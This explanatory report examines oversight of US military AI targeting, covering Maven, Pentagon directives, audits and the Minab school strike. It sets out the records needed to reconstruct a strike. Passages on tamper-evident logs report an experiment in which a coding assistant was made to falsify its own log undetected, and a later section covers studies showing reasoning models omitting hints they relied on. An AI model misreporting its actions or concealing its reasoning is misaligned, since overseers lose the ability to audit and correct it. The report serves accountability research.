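Joint targeting doctrine sets out the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack, so it bears more directly on Maven than a weapons policy does. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and described it in a report carried by NDTV.

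A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions. It anticipates a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

This is a forecast and does not authorise commanders to use such systems today. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. It also recognises a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but provides none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

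Commanders are expected to follow joint doctrine but may depart from it in exceptional circumstances, so it has less force than a direct order. The newest public edition dates from 2018. The Pentagon has revised the doctrine at least twice since then but has not released the current version, although it is unclassified, so outsiders can't assess how well it controls the use of AI.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

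President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. The text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), sets out a policy with four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay".
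- Adaptation: agencies should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customise it or build their own where necessary.
- Assurance: agencies must test their AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no supplier can disable it.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and their leaders must answer for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

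The accountability pillar makes commanders answerable only for obligations concerning the Constitution, civil liberties and the privacy of American citizens. If a commander approved a strike on a school abroad because of an outdated record, the law of armed conflict and the military's own regulations would apply instead.

Assurance matters more for targeting. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. This applies to all AI the agencies adopt, including software that only advises, so someone at Central Command should be able to find out how often Maven's proposed targets are wrong and act on it. The memorandum leaves practical details to later documents, including a policy on governing AI in national security systems, due within 90 days, and standard testing methods, due within 120 days.

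NSPM-11 also replaced a Biden administration memorandum and revoked some of its restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The privacy group EPIC dismisses the new memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Agencies must follow NSPM-11, including its instruction to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. But it creates no rights that can be enforced in court, so a person harmed by an agency's failure to test its AI could not use the memorandum as grounds to sue.

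### The missing update and the renamed office

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. No new version had become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or finished the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a replacement appears, the January 2023 text is the best public guide to the rules.

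On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications. Its programmes continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want the renamed office to share more information with the public, as its predecessor did.

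An earlier reorganisation probably matters more than the name. Until August 2025 the head of the office reported to the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-highest official. The office now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. The office is responsible both for spreading AI through the armed forces and for overseeing whether they use it responsibly, so a delay that its safety staff recommend could make it look less successful at spreading AI.

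### Why targeting software escapes the rules for weapons

Directive 3000.09 excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover Maven, which is a decision-support system. Comparing Maven with an attack drone that would choose its own target shows the consequences most clearly.

| Requirement | Drone that selects and attacks a target by itself | Software that proposes targets to a commander |
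|---|---|---|
| Two senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 | Yes, unless an exception or waiver applies | No |
| Realistic testing under the directive, repeated after changes | Yes | No |
| Controls and data sources that operators can understand and staff can audit | Yes, under the directive | Only through the general principles |
| The five ethical principles | Yes, also written into the directive | Yes |
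| Law of armed conflict | Binds the people who use it | Binds the people who use it |

The Pentagon's ordinary rules for buying and testing software can still apply to Maven, its targeting software, which it made a formal programme of record in March 2026. But Maven lacks a set of requirements designed for software whose mistakes can lead to a strike.

The boundary is odd in places, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out potential targets to an operator or rank selected targets by priority. The directive's testing and training requirements therefore apply when a missile system's own computer does this work, but not when a server at headquarters does it and sends the result to a pilot.

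There is a reasonable case for treating weapons more strictly than software that makes recommendations. A bad recommendation can harm someone only if a person acts on it, whereas an autonomous drone's mistake can kill at once. Three senior officials also could not review every update to a platform as widely used as Maven. But the first reason holds only if the person has a real chance to catch the mistake, and hurried reviews or filtered evidence can take that chance away.

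CSIS wants faster progress towards autonomy and a definition of autonomous weapons that includes the software commanding them. That definition would cover a future version of Maven that ordered strikes by itself, but not Maven as officials describe it today, because a person still approves each target.

Classifying Maven as a semi-autonomous weapon would subject it to the directive's testing and training requirements, but still not to the senior reviews, from which such weapons are exempt. Just Security recommends that the update explicitly address AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, because it is unclear where an agent that proposes courses of action to a commander would fit in the directive. To cover today's target lists, a rule would have to apply whenever software identifies or ranks targets, even if a person makes the final decision.

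The Pentagon has recently written specific rules for AI that is not a weapon. Since September 2026, teams that use AI to help write software have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These rules may apply when programmers use AI to write part of a targeting platform, but they do not cover a language model that summarises intelligence once the platform is running.

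### Allies and the United Nations

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive issued in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, including decision-support software that is not a weapon. Australia's defence science organisation published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021. It gives project teams tools such as a checklist and a risk matrix, but it is guidance and does not bind commanders.

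NATO members agreed on six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They closely resemble the five American principles, with lawfulness added as a separate principle. Like those, they apply to decision-support systems as well as weapons, but they depend on each government to turn them into procedures.

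No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Its members decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement. Just Security attributes much of the slow progress to disputes over how to define such weapons. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In September of that year, negotiators removed a clause on human verification from the draft text. On 21 November, governments agreed on a mandate for two more years of talks, which creates no new duties for armed forces.

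Even a successful treaty might do little about systems like Maven, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A government could accept a complete ban on such weapons and still allow its officers to approve a computer-generated target list after a brief look.

After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control". Neither phrase specifies what the person must know or do before a strike, so an officer who spent a few seconds approving each target could arguably satisfy both.

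### What the GAO found about compliance

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the best public evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its AI principles. The GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, such as military services and defence agencies, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance and tools for tactical decisions.

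Most respondents reported at least initial steps to apply the six tenets, and some of the projects were still at an early stage. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in real operations, which is partly good news because a team has to look for risks to find them. But four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. This is more worrying because engineers normally build and test a system to meet its requirements. If a target recogniser's requirements don't include keeping records that an auditor can use, the team may have no budget or time to add them.

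The ten projects are under 3 percent of the Pentagon's 378 AI use cases, and the GAO did not choose them at random. Even in a random sample, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 74 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). The answers also came from officials describing their own work, who may have been too generous or may not have known every detail. The survey is good evidence that some military AI projects have requirements that do not match the Pentagon's own guidelines, but it can't show how common the problem is or whether it has led to a mistaken strike.

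The GAO's figures on the 2022 plan do not have this sampling problem, because they cover the whole plan. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April 2026. The other 35, about 55 percent, were finished. These figures measure administrative progress rather than safety. For example, one of the first efforts completed was for each part of the Pentagon to appoint someone to lead its work on responsible AI, which is useful but gives little evidence of whether the software works. The total also counts easy and difficult tasks equally.

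Staffing helps explain the delays. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. Those three people were supposed to support responsible AI across the entire department, while the January strategy required everyone else to move faster.

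The working council where Pentagon organizations discuss these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of those organizations told the GAO that during the gap they had difficulties that closer collaboration could have eased. The council has resumed meeting, but it had no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

The GAO recommended that the office write a charter and deal with the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed. It had done neither by 22 October, but the report had come out only eight days earlier. Two earlier GAO recommendations, on who handles AI collaboration and on identifying the AI workforce, also remain open, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, and they are a better sign of how slowly the Pentagon responds. The GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry them out.

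### What happened to the civilian-harm programme

A second audit covers a programme that would provide much of the information needed to judge AI targeting, though it is not specific to AI. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to be finished by the end of September 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general published an evaluation of the results in May 2026 (DoD OIG, 2026).

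By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly achieved seven of the objectives and partly achieved the other four. It had hired specialists, issued a department-wide policy and set up a centre for civilian protection. A platform for managing data on civilian harm was on track to open that October.

The Pentagon then began to undo some of this work. In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the Pentagon had already ended funding for the data platform, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. An official at one combatant command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions as early as March 2025. When the plan's final deadline passed, the Pentagon had not fully achieved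 any of the 11 objectives.

The proposed cuts explain only part of this. The plan was already late, and 15 parts of the Pentagon reported difficulty hiring qualified people. The schedule called for completing 99 of the 133 actions by the end of September 2023. The steering committee did not assign the offices with primary responsibility for the actions until December 2024, so for over a year after that deadline it was often unclear who had to finish the work.

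The inspector general evaluated the whole programme rather than a sample, so the main uncertainty is how the cuts affected civilians. The inspectors assessed offices, staff and policies, and did not establish whether any particular strike would have gone differently with the programme intact. Officials on the Joint Staff and in the combatant commands told them that losing the money and staff increased the risk to American personnel and to the success of their missions.

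Unlike most AI rules, the programme also has a basis in federal law, which requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run the protection centre. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might no longer be complying with its own policy and recommended a plan for meeting its legal obligations. The under secretary for policy replied that the policy and the centre were under review and that the plan was unnecessary. Writing the weapon reviews into law, as the Senate committee proposes, would make them harder to repeal, but Congress would still have to ensure that the Pentagon kept enough staff to carry them out.

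## What must be recorded so that a strike can be reconstructed?

The Pentagon's principle of traceability does not list what targeting software must record about a particular strike. The review of the mistaken American strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is a useful guide to what such a list should contain, because investigators worked out in some detail how people had made their mistakes.

### What investigators could reconstruct in Kabul

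On 29 August 2021, a strike cell in Qatar mistook an aid worker's white Toyota Corolla for an imminent threat to Kabul airport and carried out a drone strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, spent 45 days reviewing the strike. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved, and reconstructed the events without relying on earlier reviews. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that his team also had the strike cell's data, intelligence and communications.

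Said could use this evidence to find the main error. He told reporters that the intelligence was probably sound but that analysts had wrongly tied it to one house and one car, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They then interpreted what they saw over eight hours to fit that assumption. When they saw someone hand over a computer bag, they remembered that the attack on the airport three days earlier had involved one. Support teams who might have corrected them could add context only through a secure chat. The recorded video also showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, and CBS News reports that nobody had noticed the child at the time.

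The recordings showed what was visible, but only the people involved could explain why a computer bag had seemed significant. If fusion software had tied the intelligence to the house, and a language model had written a brief calling the bag suspicious, Said would have had nobody to question about either step. An analyst could have testified only to accepting the results, so records would have had to replace some of the testimony.

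### From questions to records

An investigator would have to answer at least nine questions about a strike, and each answer depends on a particular kind of record.

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| What information went in? | Every image, message and database entry used, in the version used |
| Which software processed it? | Model versions, settings, thresholds and ranking criteria |
| What did people ask it to do? | The full prompt, including standing instructions the user did not type |
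| What came out? | The complete output, with any confidence score |
| What did the software leave out? | Rejected labels, unused reports and lower-ranked candidates |
| What did each person see? | A copy of the screen, what the person opened and for how long |
| What did people change? | Each edit, with the text before and after |
| Who approved what? | The person, their authority, the time and the exact version approved |
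| What happened? | Weapon release, damage assessment and later findings about harm |

The record should also show which checks staff skipped. American forces "vet" many targets, which means intelligence agencies assess whether the supporting evidence is accurate. The DoD Inspector General (2021) explains that vetting is optional and nominally takes ten days, which often makes it impractical for urgent targets. An investigator who finds no vetting report needs to know whether staff lost the report or never requested vetting.

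The record of an approval must show exactly what the person approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one email, but a separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The click therefore does not prove that anyone authorised what the agent sent. A log entry reading "strike approved" would have the same weakness unless it specified the coordinates, the weapon and the version of the brief.

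### The log of one nomination

In this version of the invented port-town example, the truck beside the warehouse turns out to be a water tanker. The log is abbreviated, and a real one would include the images and documents themselves.

| Entry | Time | Written by | Contents |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:05 | Image recogniser, version 4.2 | Drone frame 88213: "missile launcher" 0.81, "tanker lorry" 0.15. Threshold for drawing a box: 0.70 |
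| 2 | 09:14:40 | Analyst's workstation | Screen shows only the top label. Analyst accepts it after 6 seconds without enlarging the image |
| 3 | 09:16:10 | Fusion software, version 2.9 | Links the truck to a radio intercept and to a record of the warehouse as an army depot. Leaves out a port authority report that water tankers use the yard |
| 4 | 09:17:02 | Ranking software, version 1.6 | Third of 212 candidates by "threat to shipping" |
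| 5 | 09:18:30 | Language model, exact version and settings | Receives the prompt and six documents, without the port authority report. Writes brief 1 |
| 6 | 09:21:10 | Weaponeer's workstation | Weaponeer chooses a smaller warhead. Brief 2 replaces brief 1 |
| 7 | 09:26:20 | Lawyer's workstation | Brief 2 open for 190 seconds. Lawyer advises that the strike is lawful if the truck is a launcher |
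| 8 | 09:29:15 | Approval server | Commander approves brief 2 and its coordinates after 95 seconds |
| 9 | 09:41:50 | Aircraft's mission computer | Weapon released at the same coordinates |
| 10 | 10:05:30 | Second analyst's workstation | Video shows a destroyed water tanker and two dead |

If the log held only entries 8 to 10, the strike would look like a commander's mistake. The full log shows that the recogniser gave the correct label a score of 0.15, but the analyst's screen did not show that label. The port authority report could have raised a doubt, but the fusion software did not link it to the truck, so neither the lawyer nor the commander saw it. The aircraft attacked the coordinates the commander had approved, which rules out a mistake in passing on the order. Investigators could recommend showing analysts the second most likely label and check whether the software had also failed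 to link similar reports to the other 211 candidates.

Some things would remain unknown. Entry 8 shows that the brief was open for 95 seconds, but not whether the commander read it. Zhao lists what an approver understood among the things that even complete records cannot show.

### How a chained log exposes later changes

After a mistaken strike, someone might change the analyst's recorded time from six seconds to sixty. Engineers can make such changes visible by using digests to link each log entry to the one before. A digest is a short code that a computer calculates from data, and it changes if the data changes. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, every entry contains a sequence number, the digest of the previous entry and a new digest calculated from both of these and the entry's contents.

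A toy rule for computing digests multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the number of seconds in the entry and keeps the last three digits. If the previous digest is 500 and the analyst's entry records 6 seconds, the calculation is 500 × 7 + 6 = 3,506, so the entry's digest is 506.

| Viewing time | Original digest | Digest if 6 becomes 60 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Analyst, 6 seconds | 506 | 560 |
| Lawyer, 190 seconds | 732 | 110 |
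| Commander, 95 seconds | 219 | 865 |

Changing the analyst's entry changes every later digest, even if the lawyer's and commander's viewing times stay the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which cover the whole entry and make it infeasible to construct a false entry with the same digest. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique of linking entries by their digests to early work on time-stamping by Haber and Stornetta, and notes that a related method already works at internet scale in Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites.

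Anyone who controls the entire log can still change an entry and recalculate every digest after it. The forgery can be detected only if another party has kept the original final digest, 219 in the toy example. Deleting the end of the log is even easier, since a chain that stops at the lawyer's digest, 732, is still valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a similar log for biosecurity screening, therefore recommends storing both the number of entries and the latest digest elsewhere.

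A chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by making a coding assistant falsify its own log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the language model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times. Logs can also be wrong without sabotage. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified, widely used program for running coding agents failed to record actions the model had requested.

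Comparing a log with a second one, kept outside the program that wrote the first, exposes alterations far better than reading the log carefully. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, panels of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37 percent of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the originals. In one test, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The experiments involved coding agents, and military networks will pose their own difficulties, but a missing entry is just as hard to notice in a targeting log.

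In the port-town log, the approval server and the aircraft's computer can serve as such independent writers if the team running the targeting platform cannot edit their records. Suppose aircraft record 1,000 weapon releases and the approval server has matching approvals for 998. If the server's records are complete, the claim that a person approved every strike is false. If the server lost an hour of data, the other two strikes may have been approved during that hour. Zhao would call those two strikes undecidable and report the lost data as a separate failure. To confirm the claim, auditors would need a valid approval for each release and evidence that the aircraft had recorded every release.

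### Why did the model produce that output?

Good records let investigators trace a strike from the drone frame to the explosion, but they do not show why the recogniser gave a water tanker a score of 0.81 as a launcher. To find that out, investigators would need to know which features of the image produced the score.

The reasoning that many language models write out before they answer may make their decisions easier to reconstruct, but it can leave out things that influenced the answer. Researchers test for such omissions by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether a model that adopts the hinted answer mentions the hint in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned using such hints less than 20 percent of the time.

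*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more encouraging study, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study tested only one kind of hint, however, and other work shows that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task, but also that models can keep writing long after settling on an answer. A current model may be able to summarise six short documents without any written reasoning, so the reasoning behind a target brief could be among the less reliable cases. Investigators should keep the written reasoning and use it as a lead, but should not rely on it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

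They could learn more by rerunning the model with and without the old record of the army depot. Suppose it labels the truck a launcher in 92 of 100 runs with all six documents, but in only 31 of 100 without that record. Those results would show that the record strongly influences the model, but not that it determined the brief the commander read.

A single rerun would tell them much less, because a model may give different outputs for the same prompt. This often happens even when engineers set a language model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero, so that it always picks the highest-scoring fragment of text. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With rounding to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

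*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process each prompt to a language model in a batch with other users' prompts. The size of the batch can change how the computer groups its sums, which can slightly change the results. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes, this difference can change which fragment of text the model picks when two have almost equal scores. The rest of the text may then diverge. A brief could therefore change because another headquarters sent a request at the same moment.

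*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that specially written computing routines can produce identical outputs every time, but warns that providers may replace a model without changing its name. The log must therefore record the exact version, and someone must keep a working copy. To reconstruct a strike planned with Claude, investigators would need access to the version used, and the Pentagon has stopped using that model. The saved output remains the only reliable evidence of what the commander was shown.

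### What the Pentagon's September 2026 instruction covers

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, sets record-keeping rules for AI-assisted programming. The rules cover the models, versions and datasets that teams use to generate or test software, so they would not require a log entry each time Maven's finished data-fusion code linked a truck to a radio intercept.

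Other parts of the instruction go somewhat further, requiring Pentagon organisations to monitor the performance of "each AI-enabled capability" against benchmarks while it is in operation. Such monitoring could show that a recogniser was getting worse, but not what it did on a particular occasion. The organisations must also manage the records that software creates or receives, during its life and afterwards. The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) similarly emphasises that AI products must comply with existing rules on records.

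General duties like these help preserve existing logs, but they do not require engineers to log a label the analyst never saw or a report the software left out. Maven may already record much of this, and unpublished rules may require it. The instruction covers national security systems as well as office software, so the Pentagon could add a list of required targeting records to it.

### Secrecy, storage and lost connections

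A complete targeting log would be very valuable to an enemy because it would reveal intelligence sources and software weaknesses. Militaries should therefore restrict who can read it, but they should still keep it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that encrypts its contents by default and lets the owner disclose one event at a time. An outside body can hold the digests without seeing the intelligence. In *aiAuthZ*, operators can make old contents unreadable without preventing verification of the chain. For strikes, they should do this only after a long retention period, since allegations of civilian harm can surface years later.

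Secrecy limits what the public learns. The Pentagon released a one-page summary of Said's findings on the Kabul strike and classified the full report, The Intercept (2021) reported. The New York Times had to sue to obtain 66 partly redacted pages from a separate Central Command investigation, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) is also classified.

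Storage is a much smaller problem. At Maven's reported peak of about 20 billion tokens a day, and roughly four characters per token, a day of its language models' inputs and outputs would take up about 80 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Video needs more space. Eight hours of footage at five megabits per second comes to 18 gigabytes, so keeping that much for each of the 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign would take about 234 terabytes, which a data centre could manage. Footage in which the software flagged nothing could take up far more. A force could keep a random sample of that footage, along with all footage from around the places it struck.

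When an enemy jams communications, a drone can add entries to an onboard chain and send the latest digest once it regains contact. *Agent Flight Recorder* also registers its digests externally after the event, so that the system does not have to wait. Until the drone sends the digest, anyone who controls its computer could rewrite the chain, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys its log. The launching unit should therefore save the software version, the target description and the limits on area and time before launch, and the drone should transmit whatever it can before impact.

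### Who should hold and read the records?

People who expect an investigation may write their records with one in mind. An officer could leave a brief open for ten minutes while doing something else, paste in a standard justification or raise doubts only by telephone. More logging might encourage this. Automatic capture avoids some of it, because nobody has to write an account of what the screen showed or fill in a form. The inspector general's 2021 report found that American forces in the Middle East had followed targeting procedures but filled in their civilian-casualty paperwork inconsistently, so Central Command could not show that its subordinate commands had followed policy.

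Logging cannot make people candid, but commanders can avoid punishing candor. Routine reviewers could use the logs to find faults in software and procedures, and pass a case to disciplinary authorities only if they suspected a violation. An analyst who records a doubt that turns out to be wrong should not be treated worse than one who stays silent.

The unit that runs the targeting software should not have sole control of the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when the operator controls a tamper-evident log, others must still trust the operator. It would be sensible for the targeting command to store the encrypted contents, which its staff need every day, and for the Pentagon's inspector general to hold a second copy and the digests. Palantir and other suppliers may need extracts to repair faults, but they should not be able to edit the originals.

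Investigators should come from outside the chain of command that planned the strike. After Central Command reviewed the Kabul strike, the defense secretary had Said, who was outside that chain of command, review it again. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that the two reviews had largely the same conclusions, so independence may have added more to the findings' credibility than to their content. But Central Command's own review could not have shown that an outside investigator would agree with it.

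Investigators also need to match strikes with later reports of civilian harm, which is harder now that the Pentagon's data platform for such reports has lost its funding. Congressional staff with security clearances should be able to examine individual records. The public could receive totals, including how many strikes had incomplete records and how many targets were misidentified, without learning any intelligence sources.

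## How can a commander know where target data came from and whether it is current?

With good logs, an investigator can discover after a strike that the target record was ten years out of date, but a commander needs to know this beforehand. The commander can know it only if the record still includes its source and date. These details tend to get lost because people and software pass on a conclusion such as "army depot" more reliably than the evidence for it.

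### How a target record loses its history

American analysts designate many buildings as possible targets years before any war. According to an official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, analysts may not review an entry again until planners consider a strike. The authoritative database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, is years late in moving to a more automated replacement, MARS.

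The warehouse in the port town can illustrate what goes missing. This history is invented.

| Stage | What happens to the record | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A satellite photographs army trucks outside the warehouse in 2014 | What the site looks like on other days |
| Labelling | An analyst writes "probably an army depot" | The chance that the trucks were only passing through |
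| Database entry | A clerk picks "army depot" from a menu in 2016 | The word "probably" and the date of the photograph |
| Merging | Software adds another agency's copy and a 2021 correction to the street name | The fact that both copies rest on one photograph |
| Ranking | Software puts the depot 40th of 900 candidates | Anything the ranking formula does not use |
| Display | The commander sees a red icon marked "army depot, updated 2021, two sources" | Any remaining doubt |

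The only evidence is a photograph from 2014, and the date on the screen is the date of a spelling correction. This can happen even though every step is reasonable by itself and nobody has lied.

### Stale records

A target record that was correct when entered can become wrong as the site changes. Suppose analysts correctly record 500 warehouses in a region, and each year 2 percent of the warehouses change use and none change back. If no one updates the records, 10 will be wrong after one year and about 91 after ten, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰ is roughly 18 percent.

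This problem is much older than AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to propose a target in Belgrade that it believed was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people, according to The New York Times (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that some American records on Syria were 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand old targets there, and refreshing the critical information took more than a year. Agencies spend this effort where they expect to fight, and Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA.

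### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. It was a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian school week. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the school stood fewer than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and its building had once been part of that base. AP News (2026) reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, teachers called parents to collect their children, and some pupils were still waiting when the missiles hit.

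*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a later Bloomberg investigation, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. AP could not verify how many munitions hit the school. A preliminary military inquiry found that American forces carried out the strike, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has said he doesn't think American forces did it.

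Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out, which made the deaths hard to count. The table compares figures from AP and The New York Times with those in Reuters (2026), DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), and Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

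| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 students | Reuters |
| Iranian officials, in March | At least 175, most of them children | The New York Times |
| Iranian state media | 168 | AP News |
| The prosecutor in Minab, in April | 156, including 120 students | DeCamp |
| Amnesty International | 156, including 120 children | Straight Arrow News |
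| Airwars | 157 to 168, including at least 123 children | AP News |

Airwars has the best-supported figure because it identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. Its total is also close to the prosecutor's. As news outlets copied the state media figure of 168, its meaning changed. AP gives it as the total, while Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults. The Airwars and prosecutor's counts fit AP's version much better.

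### How the old label survived

By 2016, a wall separated the school from the base, and there were other visible signs of the building's new use. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times also show that watchtowers near the building disappeared, that it gained three public entrances, and that someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had a website.

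One American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in an intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official targeting database. Other staff reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry. The DIA's data still labelled the building a military target when Central Command received it, and officers there used that data to set the coordinates for the strike.

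Cohen's sources said that, for the sake of "expediency" at the start of the war, senior commanders bypassed the targeting system's warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. According to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, and analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first. That order makes sense for protecting aircrews, but it left fixed buildings, where civilians may have moved in, until last.

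Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody on that team reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials who told Bloomberg about the missing review were unsure whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

Almost all of this comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished investigation. The accounts agree that the record was out of date, but the news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was reckless and a war crime. The mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, planners may have combined a newer report about a person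 with an old record about a building. No public account explains how the two were related.

### What is known about the role of AI

Nobody has shown that AI mislabelled the school. Just Security explains that the military label dates from when the building belonged to the base. The building was separate from the base by 2016, a year before Project Maven began. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

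By September, the officials involved in the inquiry also described an overreliance on AI. They told Bloomberg that the school was entered into Maven under its old classification and that the system then included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Much of the work of preparing such lists, which had once taken staff hours, now took minutes. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

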